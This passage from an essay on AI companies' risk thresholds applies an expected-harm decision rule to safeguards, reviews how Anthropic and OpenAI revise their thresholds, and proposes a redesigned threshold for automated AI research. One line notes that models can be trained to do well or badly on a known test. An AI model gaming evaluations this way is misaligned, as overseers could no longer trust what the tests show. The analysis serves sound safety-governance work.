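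$$H = 0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$5\text{ billion}$$

Suppose the company spends $1 billion on computing and the safeguards add 20%, or $200 million. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives 20% as the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. At that cost, the safeguards are worth adding if the chance of danger is above $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4%.

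| Situation | Chance of danger | Expected harm prevented | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | $500 million | Yes |
| After a pass | 14.3% | $714 million | Yes |
| After a fail | 2.7% | $135 million | No |
| After a pass, following 19 confirmed false alarms | 3.8% | $192 million | No |

The company should have the safeguards in place before it runs the test. If the model passes, little changes, and only a fail would justify removing them. When the possible harm is this severe, a weak test is more useful for deciding when to relax safeguards than for deciding when to introduce them.

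Repeated false alarms would eventually change the answer. A 14.3% chance is one in seven, so the company can reason as if it had already seen seven models pass, one of them dangerous. After $k$ more models pass and prove harmless, the estimate becomes $1/(7+k)$, which first falls below 4% when $k$ is 19. If the work lost by blocked researchers raised the cost of the safeguards to $300 million, ten false alarms would be enough to change the answer.

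The company has to confirm that those alarms were false, for example with laboratory trials. The absence of an outbreak is very weak evidence, because even a dangerous model with no safeguards would have only a 1% chance of causing one. It would lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only from 14.3% to 14.2%. Old false alarms also become less relevant as models improve.

The rule doesn't justify every precaution. If the company's only option were a delay costing $1 billion, the chance that the model is dangerous would have to exceed 20%, so a pass on this test wouldn't be enough to justify the delay. If the outbreak would cause only $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya did, the $200 million safeguards wouldn't be worth adding, because even if the model were certainly dangerous they would prevent an expected $50 million of harm.

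### Changing a threshold

Companies need to be able to correct bad thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must list the changes and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but no outside body can block a change.

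Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would like outsiders to have a larger role. Of the survey's 98 statements, they most supported the one saying outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and least supported the one saying companies alone should set them. One reasonable arrangement would let a company tighten a threshold whenever it liked but require an outside reviewer's consent to loosen one.

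The reviewer would have to judge whether the company was correcting a mistake or moving the goalposts. The company has grounds for a correction if it learns something about the test, for example that a harmless special-purpose program can pass it. It is moving the goalposts if it has learned only that its own model passed or that the safeguards are expensive.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". A company can argue that its release adds little danger when people can already get a similar model elsewhere. But a competitor's release has no bearing on whether the company's own model is dangerous, so the company should present this argument as a reason to act differently after a model reaches the threshold.

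Whenever a company changes a threshold, it should publish how the old and new wording would each classify its recent models, and keep applying the old wording to any model it is already testing. This matters at OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework while still assessing Astra, as Axios reported. Anthropic has a good rule to avoid weakening its published safety goals simply because it can't meet them, and it could apply the same rule to its thresholds.

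### A new threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research requires either the ability to replace all its researchers or a doubled pace of progress. This threshold is a good candidate for redesign because it depends partly on indicator tasks and has been hard to define.

Faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone has built safeguards for them. Outsiders don't know whether researchers' time or computing power now limits progress more. The threshold should therefore depend on how much AI speeds up progress, whichever skill is responsible.

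Since coding skill can speed up research even without research judgement, success on coding tasks should still trigger a warning.

The overall pace of progress can hide that speed-up. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the wording to settle a question raised in discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. Anthropic wouldn't count this as reaching the threshold, because a steady trend might well continue without accelerating. But AI would be doubling the pace of research here too, and if the cause of the slowdown disappeared, progress would suddenly be twice as fast as normal.

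The company could measure AI's contribution with a controlled trial. It would choose one research task in twenty at random and have staff do it without AI. If AI normally halves the time a task takes, the trial would add about 5% to the staff's workload. If AI makes the work twelve times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the trial would add 55%, but the company could stop it early because the effect would be obvious.

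Elicitation is less of a problem in tests of AI research ability than in tests for weapons. Google DeepMind points out that other people may work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. An AI company's own use of its models is therefore a realistic test.

In Cotra's simple model, staff who work four times as fast double the rate of efficiency gains. With the round numbers in Anthropic's example, effective scale would then grow by a factor of $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ in a year, which is 1.5 years of normal progress. A fourfold speed-up in staff work would therefore serve as a warning before the overall pace of progress had doubled.

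A redesigned threshold could then look like this:

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Models complete half of a fresh set of research-engineering tasks that take a person five hours, or staff in the trial work four times as fast with AI | Measure the speed-up every month, give an outside reviewer access to the records and start building stronger security |
| Full threshold | The company or the reviewer sees at least a one-in-four chance that AI makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be | Put the stronger security and monitoring in place, and publish an argument that the models are safe before training a more capable one |

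Using a one-in-four chance avoids a dispute over whether the speed-up is 1.97 or 2, a difference nobody can measure. The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, and the company should use the decision rule to set the real one.

This design starts outside review at the warning level because Anthropic's policy requires it only if the company concludes that its models have crossed the threshold or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. If the company wrongly concludes that they haven't crossed it, the policy may not require anyone outside to check.

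The new version would have given a warning by January 2026, when Opus 4.5 could do about half of the five-hour tasks. It would probably have triggered the full threshold in August, when Anthropic's confidential estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold in November. But good levels are easy to choose with hindsight, so this comparison is weak evidence that the new version would work better in future.

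### Slow thresholds and vague ones

Developers might object that a procedure like this takes too long, since newer models came out before Active Site had finished its laboratory trial. But frequent testing can leave teams too little time to improve their tests. Anthropic found this when it ran full assessments every three months, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

The decision rule lets developers add safeguards on weak evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra, so they don't have to wait for the slow test. That test is still useful for checking the quick tests and deciding whether to relax the safeguards.

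Developers can also start with a rough threshold and improve it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argues that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. Iteration doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer can't refine a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of, as happened with cryptography.

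Another objection is that companies can evade vague thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. The post also notes that the High cyber threshold requires a model to automate parts of an attack, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it can do that.

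Exact numerical thresholds have a different weakness, which is that developers can train their models to do well or badly on a known test. METR finds that, in their current policies, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

A company can state the danger in plain words and add a numerical trigger. If a model reaches the number, the safeguards apply unless an outside reviewer agrees that the test was faulty. They also apply if the model doesn't reach the number but the company or the reviewer thinks the danger is present. This would cause more false alarms, but it would make the threshold much harder to evade.

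A company can break a voluntary commitment even if its threshold is well designed. The Carnegie Endowment primer says voluntary commitments are unlikely to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and it calls for regulation in the long run. Until then, it accepts that companies may include an escape clause in case a less careful developer is about to overtake them. A company that uses such a clause should announce it and leave the threshold unchanged.
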